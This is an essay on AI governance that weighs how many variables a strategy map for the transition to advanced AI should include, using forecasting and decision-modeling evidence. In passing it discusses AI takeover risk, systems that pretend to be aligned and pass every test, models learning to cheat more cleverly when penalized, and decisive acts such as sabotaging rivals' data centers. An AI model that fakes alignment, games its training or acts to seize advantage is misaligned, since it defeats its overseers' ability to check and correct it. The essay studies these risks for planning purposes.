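# How many variables should a map of AI strategy have?

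## What a strategy map is and when a variable belongs on it

Many researchers in AI governance expect AI systems to eventually match human experts at most intellectual work, and then far surpass them. They disagree about what governments and companies should do around that time. Some want the leading developer to use its position to make the world safe on its own. Others want many states and companies to reduce the danger together, through law, treaties and common defenses. They disagree partly because they picture the world differently. A plan that suits a developer two years ahead of everyone else may be terrible for one only two weeks ahead.

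A strategy map makes that dependence explicit. It is a table or rule that gives a recommended strategy for each combination of values of a few variables, and each combination is a cell. Stein-Perlman (2023), in *Framing AI strategy*, calls much the same thing a playbook and describes it as "something like a function from (sets of observations about) world-states to plans". Observations can be mistaken. A laboratory looks up its cell with an estimate of its own lead, for example, and the estimate may be wrong. *Components of strategic clarity*, a post on long-term AI governance, lists three things among the ingredients of a clear strategy: an account of the conditions, an understanding of the available options, and a theory of how the options lead to a good result. The first two fit into a table, but a bare table leaves out the theory, which is the reasoning behind each cell and the subject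 of most of the dispute.

A recommendation in a cell is useful only if the reader can act on it. In Stein-Perlman's lists, a laboratory can deploy a system or hold it back, publish its research or keep it secret, merge with a rival, or commit itself to stop and assist another project. A state can regulate, nationalize companies, pay for research on the scale of the Manhattan Project, attack foreign projects and sign treaties. A funder, such as a private foundation, has none of these powers. It chooses which people and projects get money, often years before anyone can tell which cell the world will land in, so it needs to know where preparation does the most good. A funder can use Stein-Perlman's advice on dividing research effort, which is to give extra weight to possible futures that others neglect and to those where the chance of success is near one half.

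Published plans are usually written for one such reader. Redwood Research's *Planning for extreme AI risks* is a playbook for a single hypothetical developer, "Magma", whose only aim is to reduce risks on the scale of a takeover by AI or by people. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* describes a plan in which the US government is the main actor and which depends on a joint regulatory regime with China. The reader's identity also affects what counts as a condition. Convergence Analysis, a research group that applies scenario planning to AI, points out that what is fixed for one actor may be something another can change. For example, a small laboratory has to take export controls on chips as given, but a government can choose them.

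### The usual three variables and the two main strategies

Small maps of the transition typically use lead size, takeoff speed and the offense–defense balance.

Lead size is how many months or years the leading AI project is ahead of the next. Plans assume very different leads. Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, sorts plans partly by the time available for safety work, from ten years under strong international cooperation down to two to nine months for a company relying only on its own lead.

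Takeoff speed is how quickly AI goes from roughly human-level to far beyond it. People worry most about a takeoff driven by AI that does AI research, in which each generation of systems helps build a better one and the cycle shortens. If better software alone drives the cycle, it doesn't have to wait for new chip factories. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* connects this to the first variable, arguing that a rapid, largely software-driven explosion of capability raises the risk that one government or laboratory gains a decisive strategic advantage. LawAI's *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance* quotes a definition of that term as a superiority "sufficient to allow an agent to achieve complete world domination". Whoever has this ability may be too cautious or scrupulous to use it, or may try and fail.

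The offense–defense balance describes whether advanced AI makes attack or defense easier. Computer security shows why the answer is unclear. An AI system that can find a software flaw for an attacker can also find it for the software's owner, who can then fix it. But the attacker can still exploit any machine that hasn't received the fix.

These variables are supposed to settle the choice between two strategies, the decisive act and the cooperative process. In a decisive act, one actor uses its AI lead to end the period of acute risk by itself. The literature usually calls this a pivotal act, and the standard example is a project that uses its AI to disable the advanced chips any rival would need to train a dangerous system. In a cooperative process (a "pivotal process"), many actors reduce the risk step by step through rules, agreements and shared defenses. Either strategy could produce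 the same protection. For example, a worldwide system for shutting down runaway AI would be a decisive act if one company imposed it, but a cooperative process if dozens of states and firms each installed a part of it under their own laws.

Real plans mix cooperative processes with decisive acts. *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap*, a summary of a plan for a responsible company with a lead of one to twelve months, describes four ways the period of danger might end. The leader could find a reliable way to make powerful AI do what its developers intend and share it with competitors, outpace them, stop them through regulation, or stop them through sabotage. Sharing the method is clearly cooperative, and sabotage is clearly a decisive act. Regulation could be either, because the roadmap's version includes both general coordination and a rule that bars everyone except the leader from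 building AI.

### The eight cells

With two values for each variable, the map has 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 cells. The version below combines arguments that recur across the literature, and no single author has published it as a table.

| Lead size | Takeoff speed | Balance favors | Recommended strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | Fast | Offense | Decisive act |
| Large | Fast | Defense | Cooperative process: the leader spends its lead on safety and shares defenses |
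| Large | Slow | Offense | Disputed: decisive act, or an agreement that the leader negotiates from strength |
| Large | Slow | Defense | Cooperative process: the leader shares defenses as it develops them |
| Small | Fast | Offense | Cooperative process: an agreement to slow down before takeoff begins |
| Small | Fast | Defense | Cooperative process: arrangements made in advance for sharing defenses |
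| Small | Slow | Offense | Cooperative process: binding limits on the most dangerous capabilities |
| Small | Slow | Defense | Cooperative process: ordinary regulation and shared defenses |

In the first cell, a fast takeoff turns a lead of a year or so into an enormous gap in capability, so the leader can act alone. It also leaves little time for a treaty, which takes years to negotiate. Because offense has the advantage, rivals who arrive later will be able to do harm that nobody can block. If the leader waits, the number of actors who could each cause a catastrophe will grow. The argument depends on all three conditions. Without the lead, nobody could act alone. Without the fast takeoff, the leader would have time to negotiate, and if defense had the advantage, it could let the others catch up.

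In the last cell, all of these reasons reverse. Nobody is far enough ahead to impose anything, so an attempt would probably fail and would frighten the other projects into racing. Legislatures and standard-setters have time to learn from early accidents, and by the time actors with bad intentions catch up, the world can protect itself. A decisive act would be very risky, and ordinary institutions might handle the problem without it.

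The third cell, with a large lead, a slow takeoff and an advantage for offense, is much harder. The offensive advantage gives the leader a reason to act before others catch up, but the slow pace gives everyone time to bargain. It is still unclear whether the leader could act alone at all. *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (decisive strategic advantage) is unusually useful here because its author first argued that the leader could, then found a mistake in the argument.

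The original argument was that a technological lead of about 30 years was plausibly enough to dominate rivals during and after the Industrial Revolution, and that the lead needed shrinks in proportion as progress speeds up. In that argument, a slow or "soft" takeoff is like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster, so a lead of 0.3 to 3 years should be enough. Leads of that length are fairly common in technology today.

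The mistake was to confuse a lead in ideas with a lead in time. Suppose the leader holds 90 ideas that its nearest rival lacks, and the rival gains 30 ideas a year. The leader is three years ahead. If general progress becomes ten times faster, the rival gains 300 ideas a year, and the same 90 ideas give a lead of less than four months. The lead needed for dominance falls from 30 years to 3, but the actual lead falls from 3 years to 0.3, so the leader is as far from dominance as before. It avoids this only if its own ideas account for much of the acceleration. When every project keeps all its discoveries secret, the time gap stays constant, as between two identical cars that accelerate onto a highway three seconds apart. The author compares the case in which 90% of the leader's new ideas come from public research to a strong wind that pushes both cars, so that the distance between them grows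 a little but the gap in seconds shrinks dramatically.

This corrected version still leaves room for a decisive act. The author thinks a company with 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably gain the advantage. A commenter adds that spying and leaks depend on people and may not speed up as much as the technology, which would make secrets easier to keep. The author agrees this will matter but is unsure whether it outweighs the shrinking lead. Another commenter asks whether dominance depends on the lead in ideas, which would make the correction much weaker, and the author replies "Maybe". The choice in this cell therefore depends on how much of the progress happens inside one project and how fast it gets out, and neither is among the map's three variables.

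### Four candidates and a test

Critics of small maps propose adding four variables, of which the speed of that leakage is one.

Diffusion is how fast a frontier capability reaches others through copying, theft or open release. Alignment difficulty is how hard it is to make very capable AI reliably pursue what its developers intend. At one extreme, today's methods keep working as systems improve, and at the other, no known method does. Actor count is how many projects are close enough to the front to affect the outcome. It differs from lead size because a leader may be a year ahead of one rival or of fifteen. Verification is the ability of parties to an agreement to check that the others comply, for example by confirming that a foreign data center is not training a prohibited system.

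Anyone could add public opinion, chip supply or the next election to this list, so a map needs a criterion for which variables to include. Matthijs Maas, who wrote the LawAI review of terms, suggests a criterion in his definition of strategic parameters. He defines them as "features of the world that significantly determine the strategic nature" of the problem of governing advanced AI. They are decision-relevant because they determine which interventions are appropriate, necessary, viable or beneficial. He sorts them into technical parameters, such as the trajectory of AI development and the feasibility of alignment; deployment parameters, such as who is developing the systems; and governance parameters, such as how well different policy instruments work. The three usual variables and the four candidates all fit in this scheme.

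The part of the definition about interventions implies that a variable belongs on the map only if its value can change the recommended action. More exactly, there must be some way to fix all the other variables so that two values of this one lead to different best actions. Some important facts don't meet this condition. For example, if a certain kind of accident would be equally likely and equally bad under every available strategy, it should make people more worried, but it gives them no reason to choose differently.

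Lead size, takeoff speed and the offense-defense balance all pass the test, but only for some values of the other variables. With a large lead and a fast takeoff, a switch from offense to defense changes the recommendation from a decisive act to a cooperative process. With a small lead, the same switch changes only the form of cooperation. Because the effect of one variable depends on the value of another, studying each alone can miss these interactions. Convergence Analysis gives an example with different variables. Considering each variable separately, most people worried about AI would prefer human-level systems in 20 years rather than 5, and easy alignment to hard alignment. But if alignment is easy, they might prefer the earlier date because the benefits would arrive sooner.

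Diffusion passes the test too, at least for readers of the AI2040 roadmap. By default, AI2040 advises the leading company to keep scaling up to a certain level of capability and then use its lead to pause for safety work. The advice changes if the company's security is bad and a Chinese competitor advances mainly by copying leaked models and algorithms. The competitor then slows whenever the leader does, so slowing early gives up almost none of the lead, and the roadmap suggests that American companies might match the pace China would set by itself.

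A variable belongs on the map only if it changes the best action in at least one cell, but that isn't enough. If it does so only in one unlikely cell, it may not be worth adding, since every added variable with two values doubles the number of cells. The reader also has to be able to estimate it, and some variables, alignment difficulty above all, may stay uncertain until very late.

When a map leaves out a variable, every recommendation on it still assumes some value for that variable, which is the implicit default. The first cell of the table recommends a decisive act, which makes sense only if the leader's AI will do what the leader wants, so the implicit default for alignment difficulty is "easy enough". The cells that recommend binding limits assume that the parties can detect cheating. All four cells with a large lead assume that the lead will not leak away before the leader can use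 it.

Plans for a single scenario have the same feature in a more concentrated form. *We need breadth first AI safety plans* lists eight conditions that must all hold for the safety plan Google published in April 2025 to work. If each had an independent 90% chance of holding, the chance that all eight held would be about 43%. The post adds that a condition is much safer to rely on when several different facts could satisfy it. For example, Google's plan needs an early AI system that can help align later ones, and it can work if that system is easy to align or if its misalignment is easy to spot. An implicit default therefore does less damage when the recommended action has another way to succeed.

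### What "better recommendations" can mean

Both sides of the argument over how many variables the map should have say that their version gives better recommendations, and they can mean three things by this.

A map's recommendations can improve in three ways. They may identify the best available action in a larger share of possible worlds. They may do less harm when they are wrong. Or they may be more likely to be used, because a minister or chief executive can understand, remember and act on them in the week a decision is due.

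The harm a map's errors do can matter more than how often they occur. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one map is right nine times in ten and each error does 100 units of harm, while another is right seven times in ten and each error does 20. The expected harm is 10 units for the first map and 6 for the second. Errors in AI strategy do differ in severity. A laboratory that overestimates its lead and attempts a decisive act may start a war or lose control of the system it used, and it cannot undo the attempt. A laboratory that negotiates when it should have acted loses time but may still be able to change course. That error is also serious if takeoff is fast and offense has the advantage, because the laboratory may have no other chance to act.

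Whether readers use a map matters just as much. Stein-Perlman judges a plan by how much it can be expected to improve important decisions when someone tries to carry it out, so a correct recommendation that nobody follows is worth nothing. If a detailed map would improve the outcome by 12 units but its readers follow it one time in four, the expected improvement is 3 units. If they would follow a cruder map worth 8 units half the time, the expected improvement is 4. Adding diffusion to the eight cells might settle the dispute over the third cell and so make the map right more often, but the minister would then have sixteen cells to read.

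## The case for a map with few variables

A map with few variables spares a minister from working through sixteen cells. A stronger argument is that it can help even a reader with plenty of time make better choices. Many of the variables a critic would add move together, so one can stand in for another. The user also has to estimate every variable and may get some of them wrong.

### Three strategies on two axes

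Convergence Analysis, a scenario-planning group, has published a map with only two variables, timelines and alignment difficulty. Timelines are the years until AI can fully replace a human remote worker at any economically or scientifically relevant task. The group counts under 5 years as short, 5 to 20 as medium and over 20 as long. It grades alignment difficulty from 1 to 10. At levels 1 to 3, current methods are enough, such as training a model on people's ratings of its answers. Levels 4 to 7 require techniques that are still experimental, such as tools that inspect a model's internal workings. At levels 8 to 10, alignment requires fundamentally new approaches or is impossible.

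The reader chooses among three strategies. In cooperative development, national and international rules restrain careless developers while trustworthy ones build defensive AI and spread it widely. In strategic advantage, the US or a small group of allies takes control of its AI companies, tries to build well-aligned AI first, and uses its dominance to keep dangerous AI in check. In a global moratorium, states jointly halt development above some level of capability, mainly by controlling computing power, until safety research and institutions catch up. Strategic advantage is a route to a decisive act. The other two strategies are cooperative processes, but cooperative development manages the technology instead of stopping it.

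The group's original is a heat map with finer gradations. The table below condenses its explanation.

| Alignment difficulty | Extremely short timelines (example: 2027) | Short (under 5 years) | Medium (5–20 years) | Long (over 20 years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (1–3) | Global moratorium gains on strategic advantage | Strategic advantage | Cooperative development | Cooperative development |
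| Moderate (4–7) | Global moratorium or strategic advantage | Strategic advantage or global moratorium | Cooperative development with stronger oversight; strategic advantage competes at levels 5–6 | Cooperative development |
| Very hard (8–10) | Global moratorium | Global moratorium | Global moratorium, most clearly under 10 years | Cooperative development |

Cooperative development is the best strategy everywhere on the right of the table because regulators have time to learn and researchers have time to find safer methods. Racing early would only speed up the technology and worsen rivalry between states. On short timelines with easy alignment, the main danger is misuse during a very fast change, and a single accountable power could suppress it more quickly than a web of regulators. If alignment is very hard and timelines are short, the paper calls the competition a "suicide race". Any system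 powerful enough to win it would escape its makers' control, so it makes no difference who wins. With only a year or two left, the paper considers a halt even if alignment is easy, because societies could not adapt in time to the new weapons and conflicts.

The middle row is the least settled, and the authors say it needs the most further work. At moderate difficulty, an AI system may pretend to be aligned, and a regulator who inspects it from outside may not notice. A central project can put as much safety research into its own systems as it likes, so strategic advantage remains a candidate in this row on longer timelines.

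The whole table reduces to one rule, which is to cooperate if there is time, and otherwise to race if alignment is easy and stop if it is hard. A minister could remember that rule, and it includes alignment difficulty, which the eight-cell map leaves out.

### When one variable stands in for another

The authors think takeoff speed and the offense–defense balance both matter, but they leave them out of the table because they expect them to vary with its two axes, timelines and alignment difficulty. They argue that takeoff speed goes with timelines because a long path from today's systems to fully capable ones implies gradual progress. They expect the offense–defense balance to go with both axes. Hard alignment makes reliable defensive AI difficult to build and uncontrolled AI more dangerous, and a short transition helps the attacker because a society needs time to adopt new defenses.

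These correlations are imperfect, and the paper gives no figures for their strength. If they were perfect, adding the two variables would only create cells for worlds that never occur. But suppose takeoff speed matches timelines in 80% of possible worlds, fast with short and slow with long. A reader who infers one from the other is then wrong in one world in five. If the offense–defense balance matches alignment difficulty equally often, and the two kinds of mismatch are independent, the reader gets both right in only 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of worlds.

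Some of those misreadings are harmless because the best strategy would have been the same. The expected loss from dropping a variable is the share of worlds that are mismatched, times the share of those in which the mismatch changes the best strategy, times the loss from choosing the wrong strategy. If 20% of worlds are mismatched, half of those mismatches change the best strategy, and a wrong choice loses 100 units, the expected loss is 10 units. If only a tenth of the mismatches change the best strategy and a wrong choice loses 20 units, the expected loss is 0.4 units. The same correlation therefore justifies leaving the variable out in the second case, but probably not in the first.

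The harmful case is a long timeline that ends in a fast takeoff. A reader who expects a gradual climb chooses cooperative development, and then one project pulls far ahead before the rules and shared defenses exist. The paper describes how this could happen. If a moratorium stops frontier research but chip makers keep improving their hardware, developers will later run new algorithms on much faster machines, and progress could jump. So the correlation may hold reasonably well while governments leave the pace of AI alone but fail when they deliberately delay it, which is one of the map's three strategies.

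The other correlation has a similar weakness. Even if alignment turns out to be straightforward, the authors expect advanced AI to produce at least some technologies that favor the attacker, and their longer discussion adjusts the advice for this. An offensive advantage that is temporary or goes to whoever moves first strengthens the case for strategic advantage, while one that looks permanent strengthens the case for a moratorium. They also discuss nine further parameters outside the table. One can fairly defend the small map as a first answer that a careful reader then corrects, but not while also claiming that the correlations make the extra variables unnecessary.

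Neither axis can replace lead size, the first variable in the eight-cell map. On short timelines, strategic advantage makes sense only for a coalition that can get ahead and stay there, and a government can know that AI will arrive in four years without knowing whether it belongs to such a coalition.

### What the two-axis table takes for granted

The paper states two assumptions. The first is that all three strategies are feasible in principle, though some are easier to bring about than others. The second is that the reader is roughly indifferent among the three before looking at the axes. The paper calls the second assumption unrealistic but adopts it to isolate the effect of difficulty and timelines.

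This makes the table harder to use than it looks. A reader may believe that any attempt at strategic advantage would probably start a war. By the paper's reasoning, that reader should still object to it less where alignment is easy and timelines are short. But if the reader initially rates strategic advantage 30 points below cooperative development, and those conditions raise it by 20, cooperative development is still the better choice for that reader in a cell marked "strategic advantage". The table shows which way each condition should shift a reader's view but not by how much, so it can't settle the choice for anyone who starts with a preference.

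The feasibility assumption matters most for the moratorium, which is ranked as the hardest of the three to bring about. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes such a halt but acknowledges that there is "not yet political will" for it. A reader in the bottom left of the table would therefore receive advice that nobody can currently carry out. Convergence also warns that a failed moratorium may be much worse than none, because it could slow the most cautious developers and leave the reckless ones ahead. If, to use invented numbers, a successful moratorium is worth 50 units, a failed attempt −20, and cooperative development 10, then attempting a moratorium is the better bet only if its chance of success is above about 43%.

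There is a good reason to ignore feasibility at first, though. A map limited to what is politically possible today would give nobody a reason to make anything else possible. *AI 2040* explicitly takes this position, calling its Plan A "a recommendation, not a prediction". In this scenario, written by forecasters at the AI Futures Project, the US and China delay superintelligence until 2040. As Astral Codex Ten explains, the scenario makes the American government wise "by narrative fiat", while every other country follows its own interests and cheats when that helps it. The hope is that a crisis will one day make governments willing to act, and that they will then have a worked-out plan to use.

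Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that a scenario meant to test a policy can't simply assume the political change the policy depends on. He reports that individual authors give Plan A only a 3 to 15 percent chance of happening, and that their own analysis gives the agreement about a 48 percent chance of collapsing or being seriously impaired within ten years. Together, those figures imply roughly a 2 to 8 percent chance that the agreement comes about and stays in good order for a decade. That may still be enough for a funder, but a laboratory deciding this year whether to slow down needs to know how likely others are to join.

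### Making political will the variable

Greenblatt orders his lettered plans, which are separate from the AI Futures Project's Plan A, by political will and lead time, so a reader starts by asking how much help to expect and how long it will last. Convergence holds political will fixed and varies the difficulty of the problem, while Greenblatt does roughly the reverse.

His approach supports a better argument for few variables than the one from correlation. Political will and lead size matter largely because they give the leader more time. Several of the conditions that critics want to add also matter largely because they affect how much time the leader has. More rivals near the front or faster copying would leave less, while an agreement whose parties can check on each other would leave more. If all of these affect the choice only through the number of months available, the reader can estimate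 the months directly and ignore the rest.

The number of months available isn't the only thing that matters. Six months under a working agreement differ from six months ahead of a hostile rival, because the rival may steal the leader's models or sabotage its data centers, and the leader has to spend part of the time on security. The value of a month also depends on alignment difficulty. Half a year may be plenty if today's methods nearly work, but ten years may be too few if researchers need a fundamentally new approach. A government has a further problem with this ordering. It partly decides how much political will there is, so it can't treat its own willingness as fixed and then follow the advice.

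Someone who wanted the advantages of both maps could put political will, lead time, alignment difficulty and timelines on one table. If each variable takes two values, the table again has sixteen cells.

### Every added variable needs an estimate

A reader who uses a three-variable map still takes a position on the four candidate variables it omits, by accepting their implicit defaults. Suppose a reader can estimate any variable correctly 80% of the time, and that the errors are independent. The chance of getting all the variables on the map right is about 51% (0.8³) with the usual three and about 21% (0.8⁷) with all seven. Comparing these figures overstates the case for the small map, because the 51% leaves out the four defaults. If each default is right half the time, the chance that the reader of the small map is right about all seven is about 3%.

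An extra variable helps when the reader's estimate of it is more reliable than the default, which isn't always the case. If a condition holds in nine worlds out of ten, a default that assumes it is wrong 10% of the time, and a reader who instead follows an estimate that is right 80% of the time will be wrong twice as often. That is a reason to leave out variables that rarely take their unusual value and are hard to measure.

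The extra estimates also make it easier to reach a convenient answer. Green and Armstrong (2015) point out in *Simple versus complex forecasting* that it is relatively easy to build a complex method that supports whatever outcome a client wants. A company that wants to race has more ways to justify placing itself in a favorable cell if it can adjust seven estimates instead of two. Critics can reply that a small map's defaults may suit the company just as well, and that nobody will notice them.

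### Evidence from forecasting and modeling

Green and Armstrong collected most of the numerical evidence for the claim that simple methods work better. They searched for studies that compared simple and complex forecasting methods, looking especially for conditions in which complex methods are more accurate. They found 97 comparisons in 32 papers, and in 81 of them the simple method was about as accurate as the complex one or more accurate. In the 25 papers where the difference in error could be calculated, the complex methods' errors were 27% larger on average. They call the assessment crude because the studies define simplicity differently. Several of the studies are also their own.

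These figures don't measure the effect of having fewer variables. Green and Armstrong count a method as simple if its users can understand it and explain how its forecasts bear on their decisions, and they explicitly exclude the number of variables from the definition. One of their examples favors a long list. A researcher pooled all 27 variables from nine established models for forecasting US presidential elections and gave each the same weight. The combined model's errors were 48% lower than the typical model's and 29% lower than the best model's.

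Another study in the review instead supports using fewer variables. It used 34 past cases to forecast television audiences for sporting events, and a formula with one variable had 37% less error than two formulas with more variables fitted to the same data. The two results are consistent if adding variables does harm because each variable's effect is estimated from too few cases, a problem the election model avoided by giving every variable the same weight.

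A strategy map can't easily copy the election model. Equal weights work when each variable's effect has a known direction and the effects add up. In the eight cells they don't add up, because the effect of an offensive advantage depends on the size of the lead. There are also no past transitions to advanced AI to learn from, so every cell rests on judgment.

Green and Armstrong's evidence on judgment comes from conflicts, the closest cases in their review to AI strategy. In one test, naval postgraduate students and novices forecast the decisions in nine conflicts by thinking through each party's role. Neither group was much more accurate than guessing, which would get 28% right. In another, Green gave people short descriptions of eight conflicts and had them act out the parties' roles. Their forecasts had 47% less error than those of game theory experts. These results should lower confidence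 in any map that experts fill in by reasoning about what governments and companies will do, however many variables it has.

Puy, Beneventano and colleagues (2022), in *Models with higher effective dimensions tend to produce more uncertain estimates*, studied a situation closer to the AI strategist's, in which there are no data to check a model against. They gave each uncertain input a range of plausible values, ran the model many times and measured how widely the results spread. They also measured how many inputs actually influenced the result and how strongly the inputs interacted. Across more than two million artificial models, the spread tended to grow as inputs and interactions increased. Extra inputs did not always widen it, and extra interactions could widen it even with the same number of inputs. Strategy maps are full of interactions, so this is a serious warning for anyone who wants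 to enlarge one.

In one of Puy and colleagues' examples, a model of a nuclear waste site follows radioactive material from the waste through a protective buffer into the rock and groundwater, and finally into drinking water. The number of influential inputs rises from one to two, then five, then six, and the uncertainty grows most when the material enters the rock. They conclude that regulators should limit the radioactivity leaving the buffer, which is fairly predictable, instead of the dose that eventually reaches people. By analogy, a strategy map might do better with conditions observable before takeoff, such as the current lead, than with guesses about the world afterward.

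But a wide range of results isn't necessarily wrong, and a small model can give a narrow range simply because its builder has fixed something that nobody knows. Puy and colleagues show this with estimates of the water that farmers need for irrigation. About 50 equations exist for one step of the calculation, and two of the most common can give results that differ by a factor of two or more. A modeler who picks one equation narrows the range without a good reason. Puy and colleagues sum up their position as "model responsibly" rather than "simple is beautiful". An implicit default in a strategy map narrows its range in the same way.

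Their most useful example for choosing variables compares three models of a spreading virus. The simplest generally gave the least uncertain results, a version with vaccination was almost as precise, and a version with several vaccination strategies was much less precise. They would use the simplest to project infections and the second to judge the effects of vaccination, since a model without vaccination can't inform a decision about it.

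### A stopping rule for a choice made once

Forecasters make many predictions and learn their average error, so a method that is usually better is worth adopting. But the transition to advanced AI will probably happen once, and a map that is right more often may still be wrong in the one cell that matters. Decision analysts have more experience with one-time decisions. The decision analyst Lawrence Phillips called a model "requisite" if its form and content are sufficient to solve a particular problem.

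*A theory of requisite decision models* (1984) describes how the people who own the problem build a first model with a specialist and look at its results. If the results make them uneasy, they work out why and develop the model further. They also vary the assumptions, and they stop when this gives them no new intuitions. A variable therefore belongs in the model only if it changes how the decision-makers see the choice.

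*Requisite decision modelling* (1982) describes a company that had to decide whether to keep making an old product, which the government might soon ban, or introduce an improved one, which was safe from the ban but might lose customers to competitors using microchips. The model covered ten years and described the consequences by three attributes. The directors disagreed about the uncertainties, so they made the assumptions more and more pessimistic until the old product came out ahead. At that point, no director believed all of the assumptions. They agreed to introduce the new product without settling any of their disagreements about the future. A larger model could have described the microchip market better, but it probably would not have changed their decision.

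This is the most persuasive argument for a small map, because it concerns a single choice under deep uncertainty and gives a reason to stop adding detail. But it comes from one board's choice between two products, and the directors could question the model in person. Readers of a published AI map have different powers and can't question it. The stopping rule also depends on who builds the model, because a group that shares a blind spot will run out of new intuitions early. Phillips thought a model was more likely to be adequate if its builders held a variety of views and argued with one another.

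Someone who favors cooperative AI development can apply the directors' test by making alignment harder and timelines shorter until the moratorium becomes the better strategy, and then asking whether anybody believes those assumptions. Some people do believe them. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* starts from the argument of a 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that superintelligence built with anything like current techniques would lead to human extinction. The proposal also mentions other leading experts who put the chance of extinction at around 10%. Readers with such different views about alignment will not converge on one strategy as the directors did, and a map that leaves out alignment difficulty would hide what they disagree about.

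## The case for adding alignment difficulty, actor count, verification and diffusion

Critics of small maps can turn this complaint about alignment difficulty into a general argument with three premises:

1. A map that omits a variable still assumes something about it.
2. For some of the omitted variables, the assumption is doubtful.
3. If the assumption is wrong, a different strategy is best in at least one cell.

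If all of this is true, some of the map's recommendations are unreliable in a way the reader can't see. The critics conclude that alignment difficulty, actor count, verification and diffusion belong on the map.

The claim about hidden assumptions is true, but in a weaker form than it seems. The eight-cell map recommends a decisive act when the lead is large, takeoff is fast and offense has the advantage. A mapmaker can recommend this without believing that alignment is easy. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the act is worth 60 units if the leader's AI does what the leader wants and −100 if it doesn't, and that negotiating is worth 10 either way. The act is then the better choice if the chance that the AI can be trusted is above about 69%. The recommendation therefore assumes that this chance is above some threshold, which the map doesn't state. A mapmaker who puts the chance at 80% and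 one who is certain would make the same recommendation, and a reader who puts it at 50% can't tell from the map that the advice doesn't apply to them.

A mapmaker can also leave out a variable without assuming a value for it if the variable doesn't change the best strategy. For example, ordinary regulation might be the best strategy in the last cell whether there are three rivals or thirty.

A small map that omits whether the AI works relies on its readers to remember to ask. A laboratory about to use its own system will probably ask, but a funder or minister who reads the map years before the system exists is less likely to. Anyone who defends the omission by saying that a sensible leader would ask anyway also concedes that the variable matters.

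The best way to find out whether a new variable changes the advice is to hold one cell of the eight-cell map fixed and vary only that variable. The table does this once for each new variable.

| New variable | Cell held fixed (lead, takeoff, balance) | Advice under the implicit default | Advice if the default is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment difficulty | Large, fast, offense | Easy enough: decisive act | Too hard: use the lead for safety work and seek a halt that also binds the leader |
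| Actor count | Large, fast, offense | One rival: decisive act | Five rivals: negotiate from strength |
| Verification | Small, fast, offense | Parties can detect cheating: agreement to slow down | They can't: develop the means of checking first |
| Diffusion | Large, fast, offense | Secrets hold: decisive act | Secrets leak: treat the lead as small and seek an agreement before takeoff |

Three of the four changes happen in the only cell that clearly recommends a decisive act. That recommendation holds only if the system is trustworthy, rivals are few and security is good. A defender of the small map could therefore answer much of the criticism by listing these conditions under that cell instead of adding columns. But each of the four variables also affects other cells, which strengthens the case for adding them.

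### Alignment difficulty

A decisive act requires an AI system that can do something very dangerous on the leader's behalf. If the leader can't trust that system, a one-year lead only makes the leader the first to deploy something it can't control. The problem is worse when offense has the advantage, because nobody could then defend against a system that turned on its makers.

Hard alignment and an offensive advantage may well be correlated, but they push the advice in opposite directions, so one variable can't stand in for both. The paper behind the two-axis table treats them as usually going together, so a mapmaker might fold one into the other. Worlds with hard alignment would then land in the cells marked "offense". With a large lead and a fast takeoff, the map's advice would be a decisive act in the worlds where it is most likely to end in disaster.

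Lead size can account for part of alignment difficulty. A mapmaker can subtract the months of safety work that alignment requires from the leader's lead and call the rest the usable lead. A leader who is 12 months ahead and needs 8 months of safety work has 4 usable months. If the work takes 18 months, the leader has no usable lead and belongs in the cells for a small lead.

Subtracting the months that alignment would take from the leader's lead works as long as somebody can estimate those months. It fails if no known method works, because then no lead is long enough. The advice for small leads would also be wrong, since most of it involves sharing AI-based defenses, and those defenses would have the same flaw as the leader's system. The subtraction also fails if the leader can't tell when the work is finished, since a system that pretends to be aligned could pass every test. The map therefore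 still needs a variable for whether the leader would have good evidence that its system is safe.

However, the leader may not need to trust a very capable system if a narrow tool is enough for the act. For example, a program that only finds flaws in the software running large chip clusters might disable a rival's data centers without having any goals worth worrying about. How much alignment difficulty matters in this cell therefore depends on how capable a system the act requires.

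Recent evidence gives little support for the default that alignment is easy enough. In lectures published as *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), Paul Christiano, who helped invent the method of training AI on people's ratings of its answers, calls current fixes "promising but partial". Penalizing a model for cheating sometimes teaches it to cheat more cleverly. He thinks that if developers built AI as fast and as easily as they could, the chance of an AI takeover would be something like 50%. A leader who took this as a rough guide to its own system would be well below the 69% in the example. Christiano says that any such number is a subjective opinion, and he hopes the real risk is much lower because developers won't take the fastest route.

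### Actor count

A leader who wants to end the period of danger alone has to stop every project that could catch up. If each attempt to stop a rival has an independent 90% chance of success, the chance of stopping them all is 90% with one rival and 59% with five. With the payoffs used above, and a system the leader can trust, acting is worth 44 units against one rival and about −6 against five. Negotiating is worth 10 units, so it is worse than acting when there is one rival and better when there are five.

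This example favors the critics in two ways. The chances are probably not independent, because rivals who train on the same kind of chip may all be vulnerable to the same attack. Negotiating would also be less valuable with more rivals, since more parties would have to sign the agreement and keep to it. The advice changes only if extra rivals reduce the value of the act faster than the value of negotiating.

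But an agreement can have fewer parties than there are AI projects. *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Rodriguez and Cox's summary of an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, describes a deal that would begin with the US and China. It would eventually include every country that controls a major AI program or part of the chip supply chain. Each country would regulate its own companies and could check what the others were doing.

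The right number of actors therefore depends on who is reading the map and what cutoff they use. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many tests into one index of capability. In its table from May 2026, the best models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta are within about four points of one another. Counting every company within ten points of the leader adds at least three Chinese ones: Moonshot, Alibaba and Z.ai. A laboratory would therefore count at least four or at least seven leading companies, depending on the cutoff, while a diplomat would count two governments.

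The distinction affects what the US government can do. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies in the White House's AI accord are SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. They agreed to hire external auditors by the end of 2026. If the audits aren't enough, the US government can pass a law that binds all six companies, but it can't bind Moonshot that way.

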